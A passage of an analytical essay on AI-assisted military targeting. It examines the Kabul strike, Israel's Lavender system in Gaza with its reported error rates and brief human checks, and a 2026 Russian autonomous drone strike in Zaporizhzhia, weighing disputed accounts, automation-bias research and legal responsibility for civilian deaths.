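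The reply is right that the people who write a rule are not to blame for every death that occurs under it, but by the same reasoning they must show that they looked for something better. Said's recommendations after Kabul were modest. He called for procedures to counter confirmation bias, better sharing of information during a mission, and a review of how teams check for civilians. None of these required giving up self-defence. Textbooks had covered confirmation bias for decades, and investigators had already seen it in the American attack on a hospital in Kunduz in 2015. The Pentagon created civilian-protection teams after Kabul but later cut most of them by roughly 90 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*.

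Holding one person more responsible also doesn't make another less responsible. If the people who wrote the rules are more responsible than anyone had noticed, the analyst who took careful handling as a sign of explosives may still be just as responsible as before.

### The human in the comparison

Heller, a professor of international law, cites the Kabul strike in arguing against critics of autonomous weapons. He says they compare machines with a soldier who perceives accurately, reasons well, controls fear and anger, and acts accordingly, and that no such soldier exists. In one set of experiments he cites, Patriot operators judged the same aircraft differently depending on the order in which they received information about it, because they stuck with whatever they learned first. Military cadets who had just seen pictures of Middle Eastern men in traditional dress were more likely to mistake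 tools for guns. Heller concludes that autonomous weapons will eventually comply with the law of war better than people do.

His criticism is fair, and it applies to much of the writing about human judgment. The people following Ahmadi had hours of video and several drones, and humans made every decision, yet they mistook a man's drive home for the approach to an attack. Software that only counted the people in the courtyard might have saved all ten people who died.

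The prediction is weaker, since it compares people as they are with machines as they may become, and so idealises the machines. It also treats people and machines as more separate than they are. Analysts decided that the compound belonged to ISIS-K and that they should look for a white Corolla. If they had given those criteria to a machine, it could have found Ahmadi's car in seconds, and perhaps a few hundred others. A machine doesn't get tired or frightened, but it can work from a mistaken premise supplied by people who were, and it won't necessarily be better at recognising that a man's canisters contain water.

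## Lavender in Gaza: a known error rate and a brief human check

The team in Kabul followed one man for eight hours before killing him. Israeli intelligence officers said that in Gaza two years later, the person approving a strike on a suspect's home often spent about 20 seconds on the decision, because software had already marked the suspect as a militant.

The software, Lavender, came into heavy use after 7 October 2023, when fighters led by Hamas, the armed movement that ruled Gaza, killed about 1,200 people in Israel and took some 250 hostages. Unlike the American analysts who misread the trips a car made, the officers who used Lavender had a figure for how often such mistakes happened. They said that the army had checked a sample, found that about one name in ten was wrong, and gone ahead with using the software.

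### From a score to a strike

The public learned of the software from *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation by the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call. For it, Yuval Abraham interviewed six unnamed intelligence officers who had served in the war and used AI to find targets.

The process they described starts with people the army already believes to be militants. The software learns what these people have in common, then searches for the same patterns in the surveillance data that Israel collects on most of Gaza's roughly 2.3 million residents. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, suggests that such patterns might include belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months. Lavender gives nearly everybody a score from 1 to 100. The army picks a cut-off and treats anyone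 above it as a suspected member of the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group.

Who Lavender marked depended on people's choices about its training data and the cut-off for marking someone. One source said that the training data had included civil defence workers, who rescue people from rubble and worked for the Hamas-run government, so the software could learn to treat a rescuer's habits as signs of a fighter. The cut-off also changed, and an officer said that when the army defined an operative more broadly, Lavender began marking police officers and civil defence staff. At its peak, it marked as many as 37,000 people.

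About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender was right about a person's affiliation with Hamas 90 per cent of the time. The army then approved its sweeping use. After that, the sources said, when Lavender marked someone as a target, officers had to treat it more or less as an order, and did not have to ask why the software had chosen that person or look at the raw intelligence. One officer said he handled dozens of targets a day and spent 20 seconds on each, mainly making sure that the target was a man, since the military wings have no women.

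The air force usually bombed the men at home, often at night, because they were easiest to find there. Another program, "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a marked man entered his house. If he left again before the bomb fell, it killed only his family.

### What the army disputes

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected this account at once. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) quotes the IDF's reply that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. The Washington Times (2024) carried a broader denial, in which the IDF said it used no AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist" and that its analysts had to examine each target independently.

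The first denial is easier to reconcile with the officers' account than it looks, because officers can use a database as a target list whatever its designers call it. The second denial contradicts their account, because a score for how closely someone resembles known militants is a prediction. Either the army had such scores or the six officers were wrong about the software they worked with.

The argument resumed in autumn 2026, when Abraham and Rachel Szor released *NAZA*, a documentary in which 24 Israeli soldiers, most of them from intelligence, describe how the army chose its strikes. The title is a Hebrew abbreviation for collateral damage. Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *In its first detailed response to 'NAZA' documentary, IDF claims ‘fundamental errors’* (2026) summarises a ten-page reply in which the IDF said that human analysts and commanders designate every target, and that most of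 the film's witnesses knew only the "limited, initial stages" of the process. A military source quoted in JNS's *‘No strike was ever decided based on an algorithm’* listed five stages: intelligence work, operational planning, legal review, a commander's authorisation, and a final assessment using real-time information.

The Guardian, which produced the film, replied that its witnesses included people who took part in final authorisations, and that reporters had checked their testimony against leaked documents and more than 100 other sources. The Times of Israel's *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* makes the fair criticism that the film's 24 witnesses talk about different things. Their accounts therefore cannot be counted as 24 confirmations of any one practice.

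Later independent reporting strongly supports the claim that Israel loosened its rules on civilian deaths, but the figures of 37,000 names, 10 per cent and 20 seconds still rest mainly on what Abraham's sources told him. Fortune (2024) could not verify their accounts, and *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the London defence institute RUSI, notes that nobody can fully check them without access to the systems. Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak's *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026) finds that Lavender violates the law of war, but that finding is only as secure as the reports about how the army used it. Still, Abraham's sources were officers with first-hand knowledge who gave specific numbers, and the IDF has never published an error rate of its own, so it is worth working out what follows if they were right.

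### Some 3,700 wrong names

If Lavender marked 37,000 people and one in ten was not a militant, the list wrongly included about 3,700 people before the air force had bombed anyone on it.

A sample gives only an estimate of the error rate. If "several hundred" meant 400, a 10 per cent error rate in the sample would be consistent with a true rate between about 7 and 13 per cent, or between 2,600 and 4,800 wrong names. If the army had known that the true rate was exactly 10 per cent, and errors were independent, it could have predicted the total to within about 115 names. Almost all the uncertainty was therefore about the rate, and a larger sample would have reduced it.

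The true error rate may have been higher, for several reasons. The staff who checked the sample asked whether each person was affiliated with Hamas. But Hamas also ran ministries, schools and a police force, and an affiliated clerk is not a lawful target. The staff also probably relied on much the same intelligence as the software, so they could have repeated its mistakes. Finally, a sample taken at one cut-off does not give the error rate at another. To use invented figures, suppose the 20,000 people with the highest scores are 95 per cent militants and the next 17,000 are 70 per cent militants. An officer who sampled the first group would expect an error rate of 5 per cent. If the army then lowered the cut-off to include the second group, 6,100 of the 37,000 names on the list would be wrong, or more than 16 per cent.

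The army did not attack everyone on the list, so it attacked fewer wrongly marked people than the list contained. If the air force had bombed 5,000 of the 37,000, chosen at random, about 500 of them would have been wrongly marked. Later checks may also have removed some names, as the IDF maintains. Nobody outside the army knows how many strikes began with a Lavender mark.

### Why "accident" is the wrong word

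According to Abraham's sources, the people Lavender marked by mistake included relatives of militants, people with the same name and nickname as a militant, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. Each case on its own sounds like a freak accident. An officer who approved a strike on a man with a second-hand phone could not have known that this man, among the dozens he approved that day, had been marked by mistake.

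The people who approved the system, by contrast, could not say which names were wrong but had good evidence that thousands were. An accident is a result that people did not expect from their actions. The Patriot batteries' mistakes in 2003 were at least close to that, since nobody in authority had estimated how many friendly aircraft the batteries would shoot down. But according to the officers, the army had estimated Lavender's errors beforehand.

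The men whom Lavender marked by mistake were targets, so "collateral damage" is not accurate for them either. The term covers people who die because they are near a target. Moral philosophers have long defended some of those deaths under the doctrine of double effect, which permits a harm that one foresees but does not intend if the good achieved is great enough. When Lavender marked the wrong man, the officer did intend to kill him, but was wrong about who he was.

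One of the officers defended the practice, saying that war left no time to establish every target's guilt, so one had to accept the software's margin of error. He has a point, since militants left alive may kill people, and a state that refused to act on evidence with a known error rate could not run a court either. Judges know that some of the people they imprison are innocent, but few people think every wrongful conviction is therefore a crime.

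But foreseeing the total changes what the people in charge have to justify. People set the cut-off and decided that a 20-second check was enough. A higher cut-off or a longer check would have meant fewer wrong names and fewer dead militants, so the number of innocent men on the list was partly a policy decision. Courts make a similar trade-off, but they make it openly, set a high standard of proof, hear the accused and allow appeals, whereas the men on Lavender's list did not know they were on it.

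In *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), Johann Frick argues that a policy certain to kill a few people can still be acceptable if one could have justified it to each person beforehand, when nobody knew who the victims would be. Mass vaccination passes this test because every child is better off taking the vaccine's tiny risk than facing the disease without it. A resident of Gaza in October 2023 had roughly a one in 600 chance of being on the list by mistake, and a grown man's chance was several times higher. Unlike the vaccinated child, he got little or nothing in return. Even if he stood to gain from the defeat of Hamas, it is hard to imagine him accepting the risk for that reason.

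A soldier quoted in London Review of Books' *Kill Lists* had "much more trust in a statistical mechanism", and he may have been right that its error rate was lower than people's would have been. Those choosing whom to kill had just lost friends, and the Kabul strike shows how badly even a team with hours of video can err. But the harm also depends on how many names are listed. Suppose analysts working by hand had listed 2,000 men and been wrong about 400 of them, or 20 per cent. Lavender would have half that error rate and still produce more than nine times as many wrong names.

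Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that this is how precision tends to work in practice, because armies treat greater accuracy as a reason to attack more. His article is openly partisan. It accuses Israel of genocide, which Israel denies, and says that the killing could not have reached this scale without AI. That claim about AI is hard to establish, because armies have flattened cities without it. His narrower point about the number of attacks is sound. He notes that by 10 November 2023 the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets, more than twice as many as in the whole 51-day war of 2014.

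### Deaths within the rules

Even with no wrong names, Lavender would still have led to a great many civilian deaths if the officers described their orders correctly. They told Abraham that during the first weeks of the war, the army allowed strikes expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant, and in some cases more than 100 for a senior commander. In earlier wars, it had not accepted any civilian deaths when it killed low-ranking militants. Abraham quotes Peter Gersten, an American general who helped run the air campaign against the Islamic State, as saying that the accepted number of civilian deaths was typically zero for a low-level commander, and was 30 for Osama bin Laden.

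Suppose the software marks 100 men as junior militants and is wrong about one in ten. The air force attacks them all at home, and each strike kills its target and ten bystanders. That is 1,000 bystanders and ten wrongly marked men, or 1,010 civilians. Flawless software would have prevented the ten mistaken strikes and saved 110 of these civilians. The other 900, or 89 per cent, would still have died in strikes on real militants that the orders permitted.

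This part of the account has the best independent support. Kingsley and colleagues (2024) interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials for the New York Times article *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians*. They reported that at 1 p.m. on 7 October the army's leaders authorized mid-ranking officers to risk up to 20 civilians in each strike, including strikes on ordinary fighters. According to Country News, the army told the Times that its rules had changed but that its forces had kept to the law. Airwars, a British monitoring group, says in a note with the same title as the article that it documented 136 strikes in October 2023 alone that each killed at least 15 people.

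In its 2026 reply, the IDF accepts that commanders worked with numerical thresholds, according to *Israeli Soldiers Describe How Palestinian Families Came to Be Counted* (2026). It says that a threshold only determined how senior the approving officer had to be, and that this officer still had to judge whether the expected deaths would be excessive and could refuse. Fabian, in *‘Distorted, misleading, and disingenuous’*, quotes the army as saying that its directives "never granted automatic authorization" for a fixed number of civilian deaths. The army also denies the film's claim that there was a threshold of 200, and denies ever approving a strike expected to kill anything close to 500.

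Both sides could be describing the same order. If strikes expected to kill more than 20 people must go to a general, a colonel can approve those below 20, and may weigh each case carefully or approve them all. One of the film's witnesses said that 20 "became the benchmark" and that his unit killed low-ranking men "without a second thought". The army could do much to settle this by publishing how many proposals under the threshold its officers refused. It has said only that the thresholds were much lower than the film claims, and has not given them.

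The estimates of civilian deaths were also flawed. To work out who was in a house, Abraham's sources said, a program took the number of residents before the war and reduced it by the share of people thought to have left the neighbourhood. If half had left, a house of ten counted as five. But families mostly leave together, so such a house usually holds ten people or nobody. Across 100 of these houses picked at random, the program would predict 500 people and be about right in total, but wrong about nearly every house. The air force, however, struck when "Where's Daddy?" showed that the man had come home, and a man who still sleeps at home probably has his family with him. In that case the 100 strikes would kill closer to 1,000 people than 500, and an officer with a limit of five deaths per strike could approve all of them because the program predicted only five in each house.

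The rule of proportionality applies to each attack separately, so the law gives little guidance on the total harm to civilians. Kingsley and his colleagues found one order, issued on 8 October, in which the army's leaders ruled that all strikes together could endanger no more than 500 civilians a day. Officials described the order as a way to limit the number of strikes, but Michael Schmitt, an expert on the law of war, warned that mid-ranking officers might read it as a quota to fill. The army dropped the limit two days after setting it. At 20 civilians a strike, 25 strikes would have reached the daily limit. Over the first five weeks the army attacked an average of about 430 targets a day, though many were not homes.

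Graham-Harrison and Abraham reported in the Guardian in August 2025 that an Israeli intelligence database listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead by that May. Gaza's health ministry had by then counted some 53,000 deaths. On those figures, about one in six of the dead was a named fighter. The IDF disputed the numbers. The database also omits unidentified fighters, and the total includes deaths from shelling and gunfire as well as air strikes, so the ratio doesn't isolate the effect of the rules for bombing homes.

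### What 20 seconds can add

At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five weeks of ordinary working days. A hundred analysts could have spent half an hour on each name and finished slightly sooner. Longer checks would have slowed the bombing, which the army's leaders did not want, but these figures make it harder to accept the claim that there was no time for them.

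More time helps only if the officer has new information to examine. Checking that the target is a man removes only the women whom Lavender marked by mistake. If one wrong name in ten was a woman's, the check would remove 370 wrong names and leave 3,330.

Suppose instead that the officer reads a short file and forms an opinion of his own, which is right 60 per cent of the time whoever the man is. Before he reads it, the chance that the man is a militant is 90 per cent. If the officer concludes that he is a civilian, the chance is still

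(0.9 × 0.4) ÷ (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6) ≈ 0.86

An officer who only wants the likelier answer should therefore follow the software's answer despite his own doubts, unless his judgement is right more than 90 per cent of the time. It would be unfair to call this automation bias, because he has weighed the contrary evidence and found it weak.

How much the check must achieve depends on how certain an army must be before killing someone. Under Article 50 of Additional Protocol I, a person counts as a civilian in case of doubt, but the article gives no percentage and states disagree about how much doubt it takes. If an army required 99 per cent certainty, Lavender's mark alone would not be enough for any name. The officer would need further evidence at least 11 times as likely to come from a militant as from a civilian. A glance at the file will hardly ever provide that, but a second source that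 doesn't depend on phone data sometimes might. The IDF's five stages could supply such a source, but a planner, a lawyer and a commander could also each approve the strike based on the same score.

### What experiments show about deferring to a machine

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman, Clingo and Wagner (2024) tested how bad advice affects decisions to kill. Participants playing drone operators saw a rapid series of images, each with a symbol for enemy or civilian. They then saw one image again without its symbol and decided from memory whether to fire. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, and they could change their minds. When it disagreed, the 135 students in the first experiment reversed their decision 58 per cent of the time, and the 423 people online in the second did so 67 per cent of the time. Accuracy fell from about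 70 per cent before the robot's advice to around 50 per cent after it.

The researchers showed participants pictures of civilians killed in drone strikes to make them take the task seriously, but the participants knew nobody would die. The task was also hard enough to give them reason to doubt their memories. Someone who is right 70 per cent of the time and believes the robot is right 85 per cent of the time should change his mind when it disagrees. The participants' mistake was to believe, without evidence, that the robot was accurate. Lavender's users did have evidence, so the findings apply less to them than to people given a new system with no record.

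In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) studied who defers most to AI. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants gave an answer, received a recommendation from a human analyst or an AI, and could then change their answer. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to defer too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. People also relied on the AI more when the task was harder. The sample is far larger and more varied than usual, but the participants were members of the public answering a survey. The researchers also did not assign knowledge at random, so people who knew more about AI may have differed in other ways.

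Evidence from military personnel is scarcer. Salatino, Prével, Caspar and Lo Bue (2025), in *Influence of AI Behavior on Human Moral Decisions, Agency, and Responsibility*, had military cadets play drone operators who weighed the presence of enemies against the risk to civilians. The cadets worked without AI, with an AI that favoured attacking, and with one that favoured restraint. In the hard cases, their decisions shifted toward the AI's advice, and they reported feeling less responsible when either AI was involved. The cautious AI's influence is encouraging, because it means an army could use deference to prevent strikes as well as to speed them up. But the cadets had little experience, and no commander was asking them for more targets in the simulation.

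The best evidence on experienced professionals comes from medicine. Dratsch, Chen, Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, gave 27 radiologists 50 breast scans, each with a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI. The suggestion was wrong for 12 of the scans.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
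|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Extensive | 82% | 46% |

Experience more than doubled accuracy when the machine was wrong but made little difference when it was right. Even the most experienced group, which had only five members, made mistakes in more than half of the cases the machine got wrong, though they could see the scan and had no 20-second limit. If officers caught wrong names at the same rates, they would miss between 2,000 and 3,000 of Lavender's 3,700. This is only a rough guide to how much experience might help, because reading a scan is a different task from judging a person from phone records.

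Other professionals have done much better. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure*, Rosbach, Ganz, Ammeling and colleagues (2025) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images. Wrong advice overturned an initially correct answer in only 7 per cent of cases, and the AI improved their results overall. Time pressure did not make such reversals more common, but it did seem to make people rely more on bad advice. These experts had to give their own estimate before seeing the AI's, whereas Lavender's users saw its mark first. *The Impact of AI Errors in a Human-in-the-Loop Process*, by Agudo, Liberal, Arrese and Matute (2024), suggests that this order matters. Participants judging defendants were less accurate when they received wrong advice from a supposed AI, particularly if they received it before making their own judgment.

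Training helps, but only partly. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated process plant with software that diagnosed faults. Those who had experienced software failures during training later checked its advice more thoroughly than those who had only received a warning, though some people still followed a wrong diagnosis. General teaching about AI may be less useful. Qazi, Ali, Khawaja and colleagues (2025) ran a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to check its output. Doctors who received sound advice from a chatbot scored 85 per cent on six written cases, while those who received advice with errors planted in three of the six scored 73 per cent. Because all the doctors had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether it reduced the bias, only that considerable bias remained.

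In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some of the students using a flight simulator that they would have to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Those students made fewer errors through relying on the automation. By contrast, Abraham's sources said that officers did not have to explain why they had accepted a name. They also said that after strikes on junior militants, the army dropped its usual assessment of whom the bomb had killed, to save time. The IDF says that it did assess its strikes and reviewed hundreds of incidents.

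The people in all these experiments were free to reject the machine's advice. If Lavender's users had orders to accept its marks, even a well-trained, unbiased officer would have approved the same names. If the IDF is right that its directives required an independent examination of every target, an officer who spent 20 seconds making sure that the target was a man was breaking those directives.

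## The Zaporizhzhia drone strike of 2026: people choose the area, software chooses the object

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone heading for a petrol station missed it and exploded against an apartment building, near people sheltering there. This happened in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine. Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, died in hospital. Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48, also died of their injuries. According to a New York Times investigation published on 24 August, people had directed the drone to the petrol station, but software on board had chosen what to hit.

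Abraham's sources said an officer in Gaza looked at each name that Lavender marked, if only for 20 seconds. If the investigation of the Zaporizhzhia strike is right, nobody could look at what the software had found, because the drone had no radio link.

### A petrol station 14 kilometres from the front

The drone was a Molniya, a cheap plywood aircraft with a range of up to 40 kilometres that is destroyed when its warhead explodes. A pilot normally flies it by radio, so Ukrainian forces can detect and jam the signal (Euromaidan Press, *Russia's AI drone can't be jammed or detected*, 2026). The new version has a camera and a computer but no radio link. Three days before the strike, Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio expert who advises Ukraine's defence minister, warned that Russia was using it in large numbers in Zaporizhzhia and that a drone detector "no longer saves you" (Levytska, *Russia begins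 mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia*, 2026).

Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* is the most detailed report on the investigation. About six drones flew in together without transmitting. Operators had launched them towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front line, and the one that killed three people was probably heading for the propane tanks. It failed to get round a building near the station, according to The Insider.

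The regional governor said Russian forces had been attacking petrol stations in the city since that morning, according to IRTAFAX's *рф атакувала інфраструктуру та АЗС у Запоріжжі, є жертви*, and Ukrainian authorities opened a war-crimes case. RegioNews' *Россияне ударили по Запорожью* (2026) reported that the wounded included an eight-year-old boy. Gwara Media (2026) reported that in May Russia had used another AI-guided drone, the V2U, against petrol stations in Kharkiv.

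### What the wreckage shows

Ukrainian officers, drone specialists and forensic investigators supplied nearly all the evidence. They used four main findings to infer that software had chosen the target, but three of those findings have other possible explanations.

| Finding | What the investigators inferred | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| No antenna and no radio signals | Nobody was piloting the drone | It could have flown a preset route to a fixed point |
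| Stored images of the terrain | It navigated by camera | Cruise missiles do this on the way to targets that people chose |
| A small Nvidia computer | It could recognise objects in flight | The same computer could hold a lock on a target that a person had marked |
| Code naming the kinds of target it had learned | It chose its own target | Little, if the Ukrainian account of the code is right |

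Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* makes the point about preset routes. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026) notes that Tomahawk cruise missiles were already navigating by camera in the 1980s, matching the ground below them with stored pictures.

The case therefore rests mostly on the code. Ukrainian officials said that the computer in the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia was not encrypted, so experts could read what it had been trained to attack, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026). But the published photographs show computers from two other drones, which had failed to explode. Nvidia confirmed that these were its Jetson Orin modules, which sell to students and start-ups from $249, and said that it does not sell them in Russia. An earlier Molniya without an antenna reportedly carried a different board (Mediafax, *Dezvăluire.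 Rușii folosesc drone complet autonome, invizibile pentru detectoare și interferențele electromagnetice*), so what is found in one drone may not be true of another.

Russia has not publicly confirmed that the drone chose its own target, as Outlook India (2026) points out, and Ukraine has an obvious interest in publicising Russian methods. But Ukraine has also admitted to testing, in Crimea, its own systems that select targets independently. Kateryna Bondar, who studies military AI at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians, though Rzeczpospolita reports that she made this conditional on the findings holding up. It seems quite likely that Russia flies Molniyas that pick their own targets. It is somewhat less certain that this one did, because it exploded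 and outsiders have seen less of it.

### How a drone recognises a propane tank

Russia has not published its software, but object detectors that run on small computers mostly work alike. Engineers collect thousands of pictures, draw boxes around the propane tanks in them, and adjust a neural network until it draws nearly the same boxes by itself. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, described the Russian system as a pre-programmed tool trained in virtual reality to track particular objects. Computer-generated pictures are cheap to make, but a network trained only on them may never have processed a picture of a real tank in the rain.

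In flight, the camera sends the computer perhaps 30 frames a second. The network marks every patch of a frame that might contain an object it was trained to recognize. *You Only Look Once* (2016), by Redmon, Divvala, Girshick and Farhadi, introduced a fast, widely copied way to do this. Their network divided each picture into 49 cells and proposed two boxes for each cell, 98 in all, in a single pass.

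Each box gets a confidence score between 0 and 1 for how closely its contents match a type of object, such as 0.81 for a tank or 0.12 for a lorry. A score of 0.81 may not mean there is an 81% chance that the object is a tank. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss, Sun and Weinberger, 2017) found that modern networks tended to be more confident than accurate, even when tested on the kind of pictures they had trained on.

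The software then discards every box that scores below a threshold. If several remain, it might choose the one with the highest score or the first it finds. Engineers often require an object to score above the threshold in several consecutive frames. This removes brief false detections, but consecutive frames are so similar that ten of them provide much less evidence than ten independent observations would.

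Where engineers set the threshold depends on how much they mind a wrong hit. Say that hitting a real tank is worth *V* to them, hitting anything else costs them *C*, and the score is an honest probability *p*. Leaving aside the chance of a better target further on, they will want the drone to attack when

pV > (1 − p)C

which means that *p* must exceed C ÷ (V + C). If a wrong hit is nine times as bad as a right one is good, the threshold is 0.9. If they don't care what else the drone hits, *C* is zero and any score will do, especially as the aircraft cannot come home anyway. And the score covers only whether the object is a tank. Unless engineers have also trained the network to find people and programmed the drone to avoid them, someone standing beside the tank makes no difference.

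Once it has a target, the software steers to keep the box in the middle of the picture until the drone hits something. Engineers call this terminal guidance, and a small fixed-wing drone must do it quickly. In a picture 1,280 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view, a tank four metres long spans about 9 pixels at 500 metres and 44 at 100 metres. At 100 kilometres an hour, the drone covers the last 100 metres in under four seconds. Banking at 45 degrees at that speed, it turns in a circle about 160 metres across, so it may be unable to reach a target it recognises late.

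### When a person marks the target

With most AI-guided drones in this war, by contrast, an operator finds the target on a video feed and marks it, and software takes over for the last few seconds so the attack continues if jamming cuts the link. Soldiers call this last-mile autonomy. Janes reported a Ukrainian deputy minister as saying that the operator typically marks the target from 500 to 1,000 metres away, the range at which Russian jammers tend to operate. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells a module for this from $150 and says it raises hit rates two to five times. Kohanets reported in *Russian Molniya Drones Add Machine-Vision Tracking, Boosting Range and Overcoming Signal Loss* that earlier Molniyas also had automatic lock-on.

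Following a marked target is easier for software than finding one. The software searches each new frame for the patch most like the one the operator marked, and doesn't have to classify it as a tank or a tractor. It can still switch by mistake to another lorry that passes in front. But a person has seen the object and its surroundings, no more than about half a minute before impact, whereas with a drone that searches for its own target, the person may have seen only a map.

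A drone's degree of automation doesn't settle whether a person or software chooses the target. In 2026 Ukraine tested an interceptor that automates 95 per cent of the work of shooting down a Russian attack drone, but an operator still picks the target and gives the order, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Shahed-destroyer drones undergo combat testing in Kharkiv region*. A defence source told Janes (2026) that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornet munitions in three months, most of them with AI guidance and targeting. Janes says the Hornet's software can detect, track and engage targets autonomously, but that leaves open how often a person marks the target first.

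Even in the Zaporizhzhia strike, people may have made more of the choice than the headlines suggested. Meduza describes an operator who programs the drone to fly to a specific target, such as a petrol station, where it picks out the propane tanks. Hindustan Times describes operators who sent it to an area without designating a target. If Meduza's description is closer, a person chose the target and the software chose where on it to strike. It is unclear whether the drone would have attacked a propane tank it spotted behind a restaurant on the way, but Beskrestnov's account of how people instruct such drones suggests that it would have. In an interview quoted by Gwara Media, he said an operator can tell a drone to fly in a certain direction and attack the first warehouse it sees.

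### What Ukraine's trials measured

In September 2026 Ukraine tested modules from seven companies against a moving, lightly armoured vehicle. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, detect the vehicle and lock on from at least 500 metres, then hit it while the pilot kept his hands off the controls, according to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*. Teams had up to three attempts and needed two hits. Six of the seven passed and were recommended for procurement, according to *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones*.

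A year earlier, a Ukrainian pilot had told Euromaidan Press (2025) that AI targeting was "still raw" and worked poorly against vehicles on rough ground, so the results suggest progress. But three attempts are very few, and a module that hits half the time would pass this test half the time.

The trials also measured only part of what matters for civilians. They tested whether a drone could find and hit an armoured vehicle, but the published scenario mentions no civilian cars that the drone had to avoid attacking. A module that attacked the first moving object it detected could have passed if the target was the only object moving.

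The ministry says that a human still decides to carry out a strike. That could mean choosing a vehicle on a screen, which is last-mile autonomy, or only launching a drone that will find one, which is apparently what happened in Zaporizhzhia. Both would fit a test in which the software detects the target and nobody touches the controls.

### Which part nobody could foresee

Three things went wrong on 6 July, and some were easier to predict than others. People sent explosive drones to a petrol station in a city, software apparently picked out the propane tanks, and one drone missed and hit a building where people were sheltering.

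The danger to civilians was foreseeable without an engineer's forecast, because staff work at petrol stations, drivers stop at them, and there were apartments close by. A petrol station can become a lawful target if an army refuels there, though the rule of proportionality still applies. Published accounts of the strike mention no military vehicles at this station.

The choice of object was fairly predictable too. If the Ukrainian account is right, engineers had trained the software to find propane tanks, operators sent the drone to a place that had some, and it targeted them. Nobody could have said which tank it would choose or exactly when, but the process seems to have worked as designed, which makes it predictable in the ICRC's narrow sense.

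Nobody could have predicted exactly how the drone would miss. It might have recognised the tanks too late to turn, or a gust might have pushed it off course. The reports don't establish which. But anyone who launches cheap aircraft in groups can expect some to miss, and when the target is next to apartment buildings, some of the misses will hit apartments. If each aircraft had a one in five chance of missing, and the misses were independent, there would be about a three in four chance that at least one in a group of six missed.

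If the drone had hit its target, a propane tank at a petrol station, the explosion could have killed as many people or more. More accurate software would probably have saved the three people who died, but at the risk of killing others whom the operators had put in danger, either on purpose or without caring.

### An unpredictable machine or indifferent people

In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, the legal scholar León Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) treats the strike as evidence that the law has not kept up with autonomous weapons. He argues that nobody can fully predict what learning systems will do, because they respond to countless features of their surroundings and exploit opportunities that their designers did not foresee. The operators in Zaporizhzhia, he writes, "selected a target category, not a victim", which makes it hard to say who intended the deaths.

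His general description fits this drone poorly, because networks on small drones usually stop learning once engineers have installed them, and Kushnikov described a pre-programmed tool. Perhaps nobody intended these three deaths, but people chose the petrol station, and the statute of the International Criminal Court makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack at a civilian object.

His argument is stronger about what happens after launch. Without a link, nobody could see that people had taken shelter by the wall or call off the drone, as Article 57 might have required. A pilot watching the video might have turned away, but a video link protects civilians only if the pilot wants to spare them. In May 2025 a United Nations commission of inquiry found that Russian drone attacks on civilians in Kherson province, where operators watched their victims on camera, amounted to murder as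 a crime against humanity.

An opinion article, Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons*, takes nearly the opposite view. It argues that the gravest danger comes from governments that deliberately use such weapons against civilians, and that responsible governments could use them to strike military targets more precisely. The repeated attacks on petrol stations support this reading. Even with flawless software, the same people attacking the same station would still have endangered civilians. The three people killed would be alive if careful people had instead used the same software against an isolated ammunition dump, with a long safety margin and no houses near the route.

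Nobody has published the Russian operators' orders, and they may have believed that the army was using the station, so the comparison doesn't prove that they were indifferent. The software still matters, because a force that cares little about whom it kills can do much more harm once jamming no longer stops its drones. Beskrestnov thinks this is the real danger of the Molniya, because Russia has put AI on its cheapest drone along the whole front. But the strike is weak evidence of a machine behaving unpredictably, because the people who launched the drone had enough information to expect civilian deaths without knowing anything about neural networks.

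### A disputed first in Libya and a field near Bakhmut

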